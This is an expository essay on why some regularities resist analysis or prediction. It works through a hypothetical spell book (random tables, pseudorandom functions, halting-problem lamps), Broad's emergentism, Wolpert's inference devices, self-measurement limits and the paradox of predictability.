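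An agent can use the counting bound to distinguish these patterns from useful ones. Suppose it finds 14 evenly spaced ones in a random string of 1,132 digits. Leaving them out of its record saves 14 bits, but the agent needs about 17 bits to say where they start, how far apart they are and that they are ones, so using the pattern makes the record longer. A pattern that shortens the record by 100 bits, even after its own description is included, would occur by chance less than once in 2^100 strings. If the agent always counts the bits needed to describe its patterns, having more data doesn't make it more likely to mistake chance for a useful pattern.

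Calude and Svozil go further and suggest that the laws discovered by science might be correlations of this kind, local rather than universal. They imagine a world that consists of one endless sequence of digits, with observers made of digits too. An endless random sequence contains every finite pattern somewhere, including orderly stretches, and observers might live in one of them. One of Shminux's readers objected that the order around us extends far beyond what such an accident would need, since a lucky fluctuation would have to produce only one galaxy, or even one star.

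The orderly stretch would also be unlikely to last. Even if a pattern has held by luck in a sequence of fair coin flips, it has less than a one-in-a-million chance of correctly predicting the next 20 flips, and our best physical laws pass much harder tests every day.

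## Can a regularity be reliable and still defy analysis?

Magic, in Shminux's sense, keeps working even though the agent can't explain it, whereas a lucky pattern in a run of coin flips soon breaks down. Shminux doesn't describe how a world could come to contain magic, and there is more than one way this could happen.

Suppose Emmy owns a book of 65,536 spells. Each spell has one of 256 possible effects when she reads it aloud, such as lighting a candle or turning milk sour, and its effect never changes. She has 100,000 bits of memory to spare. Whether she can make sense of the book depends on what determines the effects.

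### Effects without a rule

The book's author might have chosen each effect at random, by drawing one of 256 numbered balls from a bag and replacing it each time. Naming one of 256 effects takes 8 bits, so a complete table of 65,536 entries takes 65,536 × 8 = 524,288 bits. By the counting bound, fewer than one such table in a million can be compressed by more than 20 bits.

The effects of the spells in Emmy's book were chosen at random when it was written, and no chance is involved after that. She can cast a spell once to find out what it does and rely on it from then on, but she learns nothing about any other spell. Even after casting 65,535 of them, she should think all 256 effects equally likely for the last one. With radioactive decay, by contrast, physicists can predict what share of the atoms will decay but never which atom will be next.

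She can't remember the whole table. Her 100,000 bits can hold 12,500 entries, about 19% of the book, if she remembers only the first 12,500 spells in order, so that she doesn't need to record which spell each entry belongs to. If she instead picks spells from all over the book, she has to label each with its 16-bit number. Each entry then takes 24 bits, and only 4,166 fit. For any spell she hasn't remembered, she has a 1 in 256 chance of guessing the effect.

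Emmy might do better by remembering less about each spell. If half of the effects are dangerous, she can record whether every spell in the book is safe using one bit each, or 65,536 bits in total. The remaining 34,464 bits would hold the exact effects of 4,923 spells, at seven more bits each. This is a kind of coarse-graining, and it would suit someone who mainly wanted to avoid dangerous spells.

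An agent with a larger memory could store the full table and predict every spell, but it couldn't find a rule, because there isn't one. So Emmy's size limits how much of this book she can predict, but it isn't why she can't analyse it.

### A secret key

Suppose a short program works out each effect from the spell's number and a secret key, a string of 128 random bits. The program and key together might take up a few thousand bits, so Emmy could easily memorise them. She may still be unable to tell this book from the random one.

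The program she is up against is called a pseudorandom function. In *How to Construct Random Functions* (1986), Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali showed how to build one from a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes seems to be an example. A computer can do it in an instant, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from their product.

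Cryptographers can use a one-way function to make a generator that stretches a short random string into a longer one. The longer string isn't really random, but no fast program can distinguish it from coin flips. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the short string's length. Bogdanov and Rosen explain in their survey *Pseudorandom Functions* that any generator that doubles the length of its input is enough for the next stage.

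Each spell in Emmy's book has a number from 0 to 65,535, written with 16 binary digits. To find a spell's effect, we run the generator on the 128-bit key to get 256 bits. If the first digit of the spell's number is 0, we keep the left half of the result, and if it is 1, we keep the right half. We then run the generator on that half and use the second digit to choose again. After 16 rounds we have 128 bits, and the first eight give the effect, so nobody has to write out the table.

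We can picture the 16 rounds as levels of a branching tree. If we replace the generator's output with real coin flips one level at a time, starting at the top, the book is completely random after 16 replacements. If Emmy could tell the original book from this one, at least one replacement must have made a difference she could detect. She could then use the same method to tell the generator's output from coin flips. By assumption, no fast program can do that, so the original book looks random to her.

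The result holds even if Emmy chooses each spell based on what she has seen so far, so careful experiments won't help her. But it describes what happens as keys get longer, and doesn't guarantee that 128 bits are enough for any particular program.

Emmy's book is also short enough to list. At one spell a minute for eight hours a day, she could cast every spell in about 137 days and write the effects in a notebook, but she couldn't replace the notebook with a rule. In a 1983 version of their paper, Goldreich and colleagues compare their function to a pad of recorded coin flips that is k × 2^k bits long, where k is the length of the key. With a 128-bit key, the pad would be too long for any agent to read, so even listing the effects would be impossible.

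If Emmy knows the program, 20 spells almost certainly give her enough evidence to determine the 128-bit key. Each spell provides 8 bits, for a total of 160, and the chance that any wrong key fits all 20 effects is about one in four billion. But there are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible keys, and trying them all at a trillion a second would take around 10^19 years. If somebody told her the key, she could check it against her 20 spells almost at once. Her situation is an example of logical uncertainty, because her observations already determine the key but she can't work it out.

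She might hope to predict the effects without finding the key, by using some rule of her own. Kearns and Valiant studied this kind of problem in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994). In their setting, a learner sees examples, each with the right answer, and has to find a hypothesis that is right about most new examples. The fairly simple rules they considered included Boolean formulae, which combine yes-or-no facts using "and", "or" and "not", and finite automata, which are machines that read input one symbol at a time and have a fixed number of internal states.

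Kearns and Valiant proved that anyone who could quickly learn all small rules of these kinds could also break several well-known public-key codes. In a public-key code, anyone can encrypt a message but only the owner of the private key can read it. A spy can therefore encrypt a million messages and give the learner both the originals and the coded versions as examples. If the learner finds a rule for recovering the originals, the spy can use it to read other people's messages. Someone with the private key can decode a message using a fairly small formula, provided the coded message is first written out in a suitable form. Learning such formulae must therefore be at least as hard as breaking the code.

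The hypothesis doesn't have to be a formula or anything else a person would recognise as an explanation. Any fast method that predicted the answers even slightly better than guessing would break the code. So a regularity produced by a simple rule can be too hard to predict, as well as too hard to understand.

Both results rest on unproven assumptions. Goldreich and colleagues assume that one-way functions exist. Proving this would also settle the most famous open problem in computer science, by showing that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. Kearns and Valiant make the stronger assumption that particular codes are secure. That assumption would fail for an agent with a large quantum computer, which could factor large numbers quickly and so break the widely used RSA code. But nobody knows how to use a quantum computer to reverse every candidate for a one-way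 function.

The results also assume that Emmy can learn about the book only by casting spells, which is a Cartesian assumption. If something in the book carries out the calculation, the key must be stored somewhere, and Emmy, as an embedded agent, could take the book apart and look for it. Engineers have recovered secret keys from smart cards by measuring how much power the cards draw. Besides, cryptographers deliberately choose rules that are hard to find, and there is no obvious reason why the laws of nature should be hard to find too.

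### Effects that no program can compute

A program that only counts to ten will obviously halt, and one that keeps adding one forever won't, but for many programs it is hard to tell. The British mathematician Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will halt, a result now known as the undecidability of the halting problem.

Suppose there were such a program, a perfect tester. Someone could then write a contrary program that gives the tester its own code and waits for the prediction. It runs forever if the tester predicts that it will halt, and halts if the tester predicts that it will run forever. Either way, the tester is wrong about the contrary program, so it wasn't perfect.

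A book of spells could still contain the answers. Suppose each spell lights some of the lamps in a row of eight, which gives 2^8 = 256 possible effects, as before. Suppose also that we list all possible programs, starting with the shortest, and assign eight to each spell, one per lamp. A lamp lights exactly when its program eventually halts. The book is perfectly reliable, because a given program either halts or doesn't, and it contains the answers to 524,288 halting questions.

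But a program can compute the effects in any finite book, including this one, by storing the table and looking up the answers. Turing's proof concerns the infinite list of all programs, so Emmy's book would have to be infinitely long before it could rule out every program.

The single volume is also extremely compressible. Suppose somebody tells Emmy how many of its 524,288 programs halt, a number that takes only 20 bits to write down. She can then run all the programs side by side, one step at a time, and count them as they halt. When she reaches the number she was given, she knows the rest will run forever, and so she knows every effect in the book.

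But this may take far more time and memory than any physical agent has. Mathematicians have looked for the longest-running programs that eventually halt, using very simple idealised computers called Turing machines. Researchers proved in 2024 that the longest such run for a machine with five internal states and two symbols is 47,176,870 steps. With six states, one known machine halts only after more steps than a tower of fifteen 10s (10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10, and so on). No formula that a computer can evaluate gives an upper limit on their running time for programs of every size. If there were one, Emmy could solve the halting problem by waiting that long and declaring that anything still running would never stop.

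This goes well beyond computational irreducibility. To find the millionth row of Rule 30, Emmy may have to run a million steps, but she knows when she'll be done. No known natural process solves the halting problem, so the endless series of books is the most far-fetched of these examples.

### What "defy analysis" means

Shminux writes that some patterns might be regular "but defy analysis". This could mean that people can't analyse them with current theories, that a particular agent lacks the resources to analyse them, or that they can't be analysed by any agent whose thinking a computer could carry out.

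Often, only our present theories prevent us from analysing a regularity. If a spell's effect depended only on its first and last letters, Emmy might cast thousands of spells before she thought to compare them that way. Once she did, the book would no longer seem magical.

In the secret-key case, Emmy might need more than a good idea. She could know everything about the program except the key and still need more computing power than she will ever have. A sufficiently fast agent could try all the keys, so the book is magic for Emmy but not for that agent. In the endless series about halting programs, no agent that works by computation could predict every effect, however much speed or memory it had.

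The book without a rule doesn't fit neatly into any of these. Predicting it takes only memory, but even an agent with unlimited memory and speed, or one that could solve the halting problem, would find nothing to analyse. Anyone who says a regularity defies analysis should therefore say whether they mean nobody can find the rule or there is no rule.

### Broad's archangel

In the 1920s, several British philosophers, who became known as the British Emergentists, argued that the world contains regularities with no deeper explanation. The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad gave the clearest account. In *Mechanism and Its Alternatives* (1925), he asked whether the behaviour of a whole can always be deduced from the behaviour of its parts.

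Someone who has never seen a clock can work out what it will do if they know how springs and pendulums behave and how the clock is put together. Chemical compounds seemed different to Broad. He held that nothing known about silver or chlorine separately, or about their other compounds, would tell you the properties of silver chloride. The law connecting the compound's properties with those of its elements was, "so far as we know, an unique and ultimate law". Chemists could discover it only by studying samples of silver chloride, and could extend it only to other samples of the same substance.

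This makes chemistry sound like the book without a rule, in which every compound has its own entry. To rule out human weakness as the explanation, Broad imagined a mathematical archangel who could do any calculation and see the structure of atoms. If chemical properties are emergent in Broad's sense, even the archangel couldn't predict the properties of silver chloride without having observed a sample. It also couldn't use some of a substance's properties to deduce the rest.

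In Emmy's book with the secret key, the archangel could work out the key after about 20 spells and deduce the other 65,516 effects, but in her book without a rule it would have to cast every spell. It is less clear whether it could read the future from the halting programs, because Broad doesn't say whether its mathematical powers go beyond computation.

*Emergent Properties*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that Broad defines a claim about the world in terms of what someone could know. This works only because the archangel is so capable. A human chemist's failure to deduce something tells us very little about the world, as the secret key example shows.

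Broad was more careful than people sometimes suggest. He thought that chemistry offered the most plausible example of emergent behaviour, but admitted that he had no conclusive one. Within physics and chemistry, he wrote, an apparently emergent law might always be due to our ignorance of microscopic structure or our poor mathematics. (He made an exception for smells and colours, which raise the separate question of consciousness.)

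He also knew that the entries in the chemical table weren't all independent. For example, a certain grouping of carbon, oxygen and hydrogen makes a compound acidic. The periodic table is an even better example. The Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev used it to predict that a missing element would have a density of about 6 grams per cubic centimetre, and in 1875 chemists discovered gallium, with a density of 5.9. Such patterns aren't explanations, but they strongly suggested that a shorter description of chemistry existed.

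Quantum mechanics arrived almost immediately after Broad published. In 1927 the physicists Walter Heitler and Fritz London used it to calculate why two hydrogen atoms form a molecule. Two years later Paul Dirac claimed that the laws needed for the whole of chemistry were now known, and that the only difficulty was solving the equations. On this view, we lack the resources to deduce all of chemistry from those laws, but an archangel could do it.

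The philosopher Brian McLaughlin argued in 1992 that British Emergentism ended because quantum mechanics could explain chemical bonding, Broad's best example, without the special forces the emergentists believed in. These forces were supposed to appear only when matter is arranged in certain ways. In McLaughlin's account, the idea was reasonable and involved no philosophical mistake, but it turned out to be false.

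Hilbert and Sartenaer dispute this history in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*. They searched the literature of the time and found no evidence that anyone saw quantum mechanics as a serious threat to emergentism, and many writers thought it helped the view. Niels Bohr, one of the founders of quantum theory, wrote in 1933 that biologists should take the existence of life as an elementary fact that can't be explained. Hilbert and Sartenaer think emergentism fell because philosophers attacked it as incoherent and unscientific. They don't address McLaughlin's separate claim that emergentism is false.

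One objection they endorse seems unfair to Broad. Critics asked why the laws of motion should be knowable without experience if the laws of chemistry aren't. But Broad said explicitly that we learn from experiment how two forces combine, and that we could never work it out from the separate forces alone. For him the difference was that one law of combination covers every arrangement of forces, whereas chemists seemed to need a new law for each compound. The two subjects therefore differed in how far they could be compressed, and quantum mechanics greatly reduced that difference.

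Quantum mechanics may not have made chemical regularities fully analysable. Scerri (2024), in *A Commentary on Robin Hendry's Views on Molecular Structure*, explains that the structure of molecules still can't be strictly derived from quantum mechanics. Acetone and propionaldehyde, Broad's example, contain the same atoms in the same numbers but arranged differently. The full quantum description of a molecule begins with its Hamiltonian, an expression for the total energy of its particles, and the two compounds have the same one. Chemists usually get round this problem by treating the nuclei as fixed in certain places. Critics reply that this assumes the structure it was supposed to explain.

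Seifert (2022) reports in *Open questions on emergence in chemistry* that some philosophers still defend a strong form of emergence for molecular structure, so we can't yet say that physics has explained all of chemistry. But the part still in dispute is much smaller than the one Broad described, and his example is a good reason to be cautious about calling any regularity unanalysable.

### Aspirin

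Doctors used many reliable treatments long before they could explain how they worked. Edward Stone, an English clergyman, reported in 1763 that powdered willow bark had relieved fevers in about fifty people. In 1899 the German company Bayer began selling aspirin, a related synthetic compound. In 1971 the British pharmacologist John Vane showed that aspirin stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances that contribute to pain, fever and inflammation.

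For 72 years, people knew how to use aspirin but couldn't explain how it worked, although it was never as dependable as one of Emmy's spells. By Shminux's description, it was a mild kind of magic. Few doctors would have called it that, because they expected somebody to find the mechanism eventually.

Vane's discovery also connected facts that had looked separate. Prostaglandins help to protect the lining of the stomach, which explains why a drug that lowers fevers can also cause ulcers. Later researchers found that the body has two forms of the enzyme that aspirin blocks, and drug companies developed medicines that act mainly on one form and are easier on the stomach. Nobody would have known to look for such a drug from a complete list of aspirin's effects. But the explanation was incomplete, and Merck withdrew one of these medicines, rofecoxib, in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart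 attacks.

### Is a complete table an explanation?

Broad would probably have been less impressed by this than most people are. He thought an emergent law was "as good a law as any other", because once you have found it, you can use it to predict and control things. He also pointed out that chemistry had made great progress without any theory of electrons, and inferred that it would have made the same progress if no such theory had been possible. That was a fair description of chemistry up to 1925, but it looks much less plausible now that chemists use quantum mechanics to understand reactions and design new materials.

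Still, there is a good case that a table can be enough. If Emmy has a complete and accurate table, she can say what any spell in the book will do and choose the right one for any effect she wants. She can't say why spell 40,000 turns milk sour, but explanations have to stop somewhere, and with a table they stop sooner. Isaac Newton could calculate the orbits of the planets from his law of gravity, but he declined to guess what caused gravity. Shminux makes a similar point, that many "why" questions in science end with "because the world is like that".

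One of Shminux's readers objected that it matters a lot how soon explanations end. If there are laws outside our minds, we have to accept only the laws and the starting conditions as brute facts (facts with no further explanation), and everything else follows from them. Without such laws, every pattern in nature is a brute fact. Shminux replied that the idea of a brute fact isn't useful. But Emmy can see the difference without deciding where laws exist. She has to accept about 524,288 bits without explanation in the book without a rule, but only 128 bits and a short program in the other book, once she has the key.

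The rule also covers cases that the table leaves out. Suppose the program works on the letters of the spell, and Emmy misreads one of them. If she knows the program and the key, she can work out what will happen, but her table has no entry for it. A table that included misreadings would soon fill even a notebook, because a spell of 20 letters has 500 misreadings with one wrong letter and another 118,750 with two. An agent that has to fit inside its world can't hold a table of everything, as Laplace's demon perhaps could.

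Suppose Emmy has a machine that always predicts a spell's effect correctly. In 1948 the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued that explanation and prediction have the same logical structure. On their account, we explain an event by deducing it from general laws and the conditions at the time, and we could have predicted it by making the same deduction beforehand. By that standard, "whenever the machine shows a candle, the spell lights a candle" looks like the beginning of an explanation.

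The usual counterexample is a barometer. A sharp drop in its reading is often followed by a storm but doesn't explain it, because a fall in air pressure causes both. Holding the needle in place wouldn't prevent the storm. Emmy's machine might likewise be right because somebody has sealed a copy of the key inside it. She could rely on it completely, but she would then have two reliable things she can't explain.

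So the table explains a little. If a visitor asks why the milk has gone sour, "because I cast spell 40,000, which always does that" is a good answer, since the visitor learns what caused the change and how to avoid it next time. But it doesn't explain why that spell sours milk while the next one lights a candle, and in the book without a rule, nothing would explain this.

Emmy has the opposite problem with the endless series about halting programs. She can give the same short explanation for every lamp, that it lights up if its program eventually halts, but there will always be some lamps she can't predict.

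## Why can an agent not always predict a world that contains its predictions?

None of Emmy's spells depended on what she expected them to do. Now suppose she has a lamp and a panel with two buttons, marked "on" and "off". At noon she must press one to announce whether the lamp will be on a minute later. An engineer has wired the panel so that the lamp does the opposite of what she announces.

If Emmy announces "on", the circuit turns the lamp off, and if she announces "off", the circuit turns it on. These are her only two options, so she can't make a correct announcement. If P stands for her prediction, the lamp's state is not-P, and a correct prediction would require P = not-P, which is impossible.

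The lamp is neither random nor complicated. Anyone who sees which button Emmy presses knows what the lamp will do, and anyone who knows how she chooses can predict it before she presses. If she always presses "off" when she can't find a right answer, a friend can write "on" in a notebook at breakfast and be right every day, as long as the notebook has no effect on Emmy or the lamp.

Emmy can be right in private too. Once she has decided to press "off", she can conclude that the lamp will be on. Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, makes the same point about a predicting machine, which can work out the right answer and store it in memory but can't reveal it without making it false. Keeping her prediction private helps Emmy only because the lamp is wired to the panel. If the lamp responded to whatever part of Emmy's memory held her final prediction, her private predictions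 would be wrong as well.

### Wolpert's inference devices

In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), Wolpert proved a general version of this result. He begins with the set U of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow, each covering all of time. A history fixes everything that happens in it, including how somebody programs a computer, what the computer displays and whether a lamp is on, so each of these facts is a function of the history.

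An inference device is a pair of such functions, X and Y. The setup function, X, gives how the device is prepared, including the question it has to answer. The conclusion function, Y, gives its answer, 1 for yes or −1 for no. Each answer must occur in at least one history. The definition covers a computer that makes forecasts, a telescope with an astronomer reading it, and a diary consulted about the past.

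Let Γ be a quantity in the world, such as tomorrow's temperature. A device infers Γ if it can correctly answer the question "Is Γ equal to γ?" for every value γ that Γ can take. More exactly, for each γ there must be a possible setup x such that, in every history with X = x, Y is 1 if Γ = γ and −1 otherwise. The device may use a different setup for each question.

Now let Γ be the device's own conclusion. One of the questions is then "Is your answer no?" If the device answers yes, it is wrong because its answer isn't no. If it answers no, it is also wrong, because the correct answer is then yes. In symbols, the device would need a setup that guarantees Y = −Y, which is impossible because Y is either 1 or −1. So no device can infer its own conclusion, which means that every device has at least one quantity it can't infer.

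Emmy's lamp is a physical version of this question. It lights up if she answers no and stays off if she answers yes, so she can't correctly answer "Will the lamp be on?" Any answer she gives to "Will the lamp be off?" will be right, but Wolpert's definition requires her to answer both questions correctly. That seems fair, because she needs no knowledge of the lamp to answer a question when either answer would be right.

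The proof does not depend on how the device gets from its setup to its conclusion. More memory or a faster processor might change that process, but neither can make Y equal −Y. Wolpert points out that the result would hold even for a machine that could solve the halting problem, or one whose program already contained the correct answer. If somebody hands Emmy a note saying that the lamp will be on, the note can be true only if she then presses "off".

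Chaos isn't the cause either. In a chaotic system, small measurement errors grow until they ruin the forecast, so better measurements allow longer forecasts. But Emmy would have no correct button to press even if she measured every atom in the lamp perfectly. According to Scientific American, Wolpert assumes almost nothing about the laws of physics, only that the device exists within the universe in question.

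The result also applies to memory, because it doesn't depend on the order of events. Suppose Emmy's world is deterministic, and each state it could have been in this morning leads to her saying either no or yes tonight. Tonight, somebody asks her whether this morning's state was one that leads to her saying no. The question is about the past, but she can't answer it correctly, however good her records are.

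Wolpert concludes that Laplace was wrong "in a limited sense" to think that someone with enough knowledge of the present could predict the whole future. The proof gives each device one question that it can't answer, which concerns the device's own answer or something that mirrors it. This doesn't prevent an astronomer from predicting eclipses. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, a 2017 restatement of the theory, adds that for any quantity with at least three possible values, there is some device that infers it. However, a "device" here is only a suitable pair of functions, and it may be impossible to build one.

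### Two devices that predict each other

Suppose a red machine and a blue machine each try to infer the other's conclusion. To answer "Will blue say yes?" correctly, the red machine needs a setup in which its answer always matches blue's. To answer "Will red say no?" correctly, the blue machine needs a setup in which its answer is always the opposite of red's. If both machines are in these setups at once, their answers must both match and differ, which is impossible.

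This argument works only if both setups can occur together. Wolpert calls two devices distinguishable if every setup of one can occur in the same history as every setup of the other. He proves that no two distinguishable devices can infer each other.

He illustrates it with a grid that has a purple particle and a yellow particle in every square, each with spin up or down. The purple device's setup picks a row, the yellow device's setup picks a column, and each device's conclusion is the spin of the particle of its own color in the square where they cross. The purple device can infer the yellow one only if the two spins match in every square of one row and differ in every square of another. The yellow device can infer the purple one only if there are two columns like this. But a column where the spins always differ would have to cross the row where they always match, so the two devices can't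 both infer each other.

Distinguishability is essential, because two machines that share one switch can infer each other. Suppose their answers always agree when the switch is up and always disagree when it is down. Each machine then correctly answers whether the other's answer is "yes" when the switch is up, and whether it is "no" when the switch is down. But the machines are not independent, since setting one also sets the other.

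Wolpert also defines a more demanding relation, strong inference. One device strongly infers another if it can force the other into any setup and, at the same time, correctly answer either question about the other's conclusion. This is similar to how a general-purpose computer can run any program written for another machine. No two devices can strongly infer each other, whether or not they are distinguishable. Wolpert told Plus Magazine, mostly as a joke, that there can't be two gods who both observe everything perfectly. The theorem would not apply to gods outside the universe, because an inference device has to be part of the histories it makes inferences about.

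### What an observer can measure from inside

What an observer can measure about a system that contains it can be limited even if nothing reacts to the observer's conclusions. In *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (1995), Breuer, a philosopher of physics at Cambridge, proved that an observer can't distinguish all the present states of such a system. The result holds in classical and quantum physics, and for deterministic and random processes.

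The argument assumes that the observer is a proper part of the system, so some of the rest can vary while the observer stays exactly the same. It also assumes that the observer's present state must contain whatever it has learned. If two states of the whole system differ only outside the observer, the observer's record is the same in both, so it can't tell which one is actual.

For example, Emmy can look at a thermometer and remember that the room is at 21 degrees. Her memory then differs from what it would have been at 20 degrees, so she can tell those two states apart. But a speck of dust behind the shelf could be a millimetre to the left without changing anything in Emmy. She could go and look for the dust, but there would still be other differences that her memory didn't reflect.

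This argument resembles the earlier one from counting switches, but it also applies to infinite systems. A part of an infinite system can have as many possible states as the whole, but if an observer inside the system could distinguish every state of the whole, its own state would still have to determine the state of everything else. Nothing outside the observer could then vary independently of it, which contradicts the assumption that the observer is a proper part of the system.

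This argument applies only to records of the present. By itself, it doesn't rule out Emmy having a complete record of yesterday's world if she has gained enough memory since, because yesterday's world doesn't include the record she makes of it today. An observer outside the system might also distinguish states that Emmy can't.

In quantum mechanics, measurements on two separated particles can give results that are linked more closely than classical physics allows. Breuer showed that, as a consequence of his result, an observer can't measure such links between itself and something outside it. His paper *Subjective decoherence in quantum measurements* (1996) applies this to a measuring apparatus. After a measurement, the apparatus and the particle may together be in a superposition, a quantum combination of several possible results. The apparatus can't distinguish this superposition from the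 ordinary case of one definite result.

Mayburov (2004) went further in *Information Systems Self-description and Quantum Measurement Problem*, using restrictions of this kind to describe the random results an observer sees in single quantum measurements. If this is right, some apparent randomness comes from the observer's place in the system, as Levin also proposed. But physicists have many competing accounts of quantum measurement, so this use of Breuer's theorem is much less certain than the theorem itself.

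In *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* (2016), the Austrian physicist Karl Svozil gives an argument closer to the contrary lamp. He assumes that an embedded observer always changes what it measures, so that some rule turns each possible result into a different one. Suppose a table has a row and a column for every measurement the observer can perform. Applying the rule to each entry on the diagonal gives a new list of results that differs from every row in at least one place, so no measurement in the table produces it.

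Svozil grants that in classical physics an observer could make the disturbance as small as they liked, as when a very light pendulum hangs from a very heavy one. He thinks quantum mechanics rules this out, because a measurement must exchange at least one quantum. But a disturbance doesn't have to change the result. If you measure an electron's vertical spin twice in a row, you should ideally get the same answer both times, even though the measurement disturbs its horizontal spin. The assumption that every result changes therefore seems too strong.

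### Popper and MacKay

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in a 1950 paper that even in classical physics, no predicting machine could predict everything about its own future. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, find three arguments in his paper, including that a machine can't fully describe its own describing and that it can't contain enough information about itself.

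Popper also discussed the hero of Laurence Sterne's novel *Tristram Shandy*, whose problem resembles that of a self-describing machine. Tristram takes a year to write about the first day of his life, so by the end of the year he has 364 more days to write about. Svozil, in *Physical Unknowables*, connects this with the question of whether a computer could ever be sure of processing information faster than the universe around it. These arguments depend on how much a machine can store and how fast it works, but even a machine without those limits would fail to predict the contrary lamp.

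Popper's remaining argument uses the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that a consistent and sufficiently powerful system of rules for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Popper imagined asking a machine whether the information it will have at some later time is consistent. He suggested that the machine can't predict whether it will be able to answer this question then.

Rummens and Cuypers reply that somebody could build a machine that responds to every mathematical question with an error message. The machine could easily predict its own response, so Popper hasn't found a physical event that no machine can predict. They add that Popper seems to have admitted that his case wasn't fully convincing. The lamp is a better example, because a machine that responds to it with an error message has failed to predict what the lamp will do.

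Ten years after Popper, the British physicist and brain scientist Donald MacKay applied similar reasoning to human choices. Suppose a scientist knows the complete state of your brain and works out that you will order tea. If you heard and believed this forecast, your brain would no longer be in the state the scientist had analysed. You might still order tea, but you would not have to regard the matter as settled. MacKay thought that a free choice is in this sense "logically indeterminate" until you make it, even if your brain is deterministic.

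MacKay concluded from this that no statement about a person's future choice is true beforehand, because he counted a prediction as true only if it would come true even if the person heard and believed it. Rummens and Cuypers object that this standard would require future events not to depend on things that help to cause them. Suppose a stranger says, out of your hearing, that you will miss your train. If you do miss it, the stranger was right, even though you would have run and caught it if you had heard. MacKay's more modest point still holds despite this objection, since a forecast that is accurate only because you haven't heard it gives you no reason to stop trying to catch the train.

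### The paradox of predictability

In 1965 the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that human behaviour is essentially unpredictable. He imagined a person who wants to defy prediction and has the same information and calculating ability as the predictor. This person can work out the prediction without being told it, then do the opposite. Philosophers call puzzles of this kind the paradox of predictability. In *The Paradox of Predictability*, Ismael (2016) thinks most of us would say we could adopt a policy of defying any prediction we were told about.

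Scriven thought his example showed that the available information implies either a false prediction or no prediction at all. Rummens and Cuypers say this confuses what the information implies with what a predictor inside the world can deduce and announce. They distinguish external predictability, where someone outside the universe can predict it, from embedded predictability, where some part of the universe can.

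In a deterministic world, the starting state U₀ fixes both Emmy's prediction P and the lamp's later state A. We can write this as

P = g(U₀) and A = h(U₀),

where g and h are functions that follow from the laws of nature. Laplace's demon, standing outside the world, makes a prediction of its own, P*, and succeeds if P* = A. There are three equations and three unknowns, so the demon can work out A and set P* equal to it. If Emmy presses "off" by default, the demon knows this, works out that the lamp will be on, and is right.

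Emmy succeeds only if P = A. This is a third equation in only two unknowns, and the world's starting state has already fixed both, so it may or may not hold. It would always hold if the engineer had wired the lamp to do whatever Emmy announced. With the contrary lamp, it never holds, because A is always not-P.

Nobody can wire a lamp in the same way to do the opposite of what the demon predicts, because the demon's prediction isn't part of the world and there is nothing to connect the wire to. The lamp couldn't compute the prediction and do the opposite either. The demon predicts what the lamp will actually do, so the lamp would have to do the opposite of what it does.

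The philosophers David Lewis and Jane Richardson thought that the outcome of Scriven's example depended on speed, because the predictor could win by finishing its calculation after the other person had run out of time to respond. Rummens and Cuypers rule this out by fixing the time of the prediction in advance. Emmy has to announce her prediction at noon, which gives the circuit a full minute to respond. If she could wait until the lamp no longer had time to change, she would be right, but her announcement would hardly be a prediction.

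So the failure of prediction from inside doesn't refute determinism. The lamp's world has only one possible future, given its starting state. Rummens admitted in 2022 that the idea of a predictor outside the universe is poorly defined and might be better dropped. But determinism doesn't depend on such a predictor. It only requires that the same starting state and laws produce the same history every time, whether or not anyone can predict it.

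*Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) makes the stronger claim that the paradox implies nothing about determinism or about how predictable deterministic systems are. This seems right about determinism, but whether it is right about predictability depends on what a predictor is required to do. A silent observer can predict what the lamp will do, but no system can if its prediction has to reach the lamp in time to affect it.

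Rummens and Cuypers suspect that the problem extends well beyond contrary machines. Gravity has unlimited range, so an astronomer who calculates Jupiter's orbit also changes it by a tiny amount, because calculating moves some matter. The change is far too small to make the forecast wrong, and most useful predictions are possible because their effects are similarly negligible. Popper wrote that a perfect predictor would need a "one-way membrane" that let information in without letting any influence out, and no part of the physical world has one.

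Rummens and Cuypers also doubt that unpredictability has much to do with freedom. A simple circuit can falsify every prediction it receives, and nobody thinks it is free. If someone predicts that you will help a neighbour mend a shed tomorrow, and you see no reason not to, you can do so freely and prove them right.

### Can an agent compute how far ahead it can predict?

Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, argues that no agent can work out in general how long its predictions will stay accurate. The argument combines chaos with the theorems of Gödel and Turing.

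In a chaotic system, a small initial error ε grows by a roughly constant factor at each step. The Lyapunov exponent, λ, measures how fast this happens, and a positive value means exponential growth. In Ganguly's version, the error after t steps is at least Cεe^(λt), where C is a constant. If the agent can tolerate an error of δ, it can't predict accurately beyond

T(ε) = (1/λ) log(δ / Cε).

Suppose the error starts at 0.001 and doubles at each step, C is 1, and the agent can tolerate an error of 1. After ten steps the error is 0.001 × 2^10, or 1.024, so the agent's predictions will fail by about the tenth step.

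Ganguly claims that a consistent reasoning system can't compute the agent's true horizon for arbitrary deterministic environments with a positive λ. According to the proof sketch, the system would have to simulate the environment "to arbitrary limits" and decide for every t whether the predictions were still good enough. Ganguly links this to the halting problem.

The sketch doesn't support the claim. To prove that a problem is as hard as the halting problem, one has to show how a method for solving it could be used to decide whether any given program halts. Ganguly only asserts a connection. The formula for T(ε) also undermines the claim, because it gives an upper limit on the horizon that anyone who knows the constants can calculate. In the example, nothing beyond the tenth step needs to be checked.

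If the system proves only true statements, a program can compute the set of times at which the system can prove its predictions accurate, although Ganguly says no program can. The predictions are accurate at only a finite number of times, so the set is finite, and every finite set is computable.

An agent with an exact program for its environment could run the environment and its own predictions side by side from a given starting point. A positive λ guarantees that the gap between them will eventually exceed δ, so the agent can wait until it does. Covering every possible starting point would take more work, but Ganguly doesn't show that this work involves the halting problem. If the agent has no exact program, it may fail to find its horizon because it lacks information, which is a different obstacle from uncomputability.

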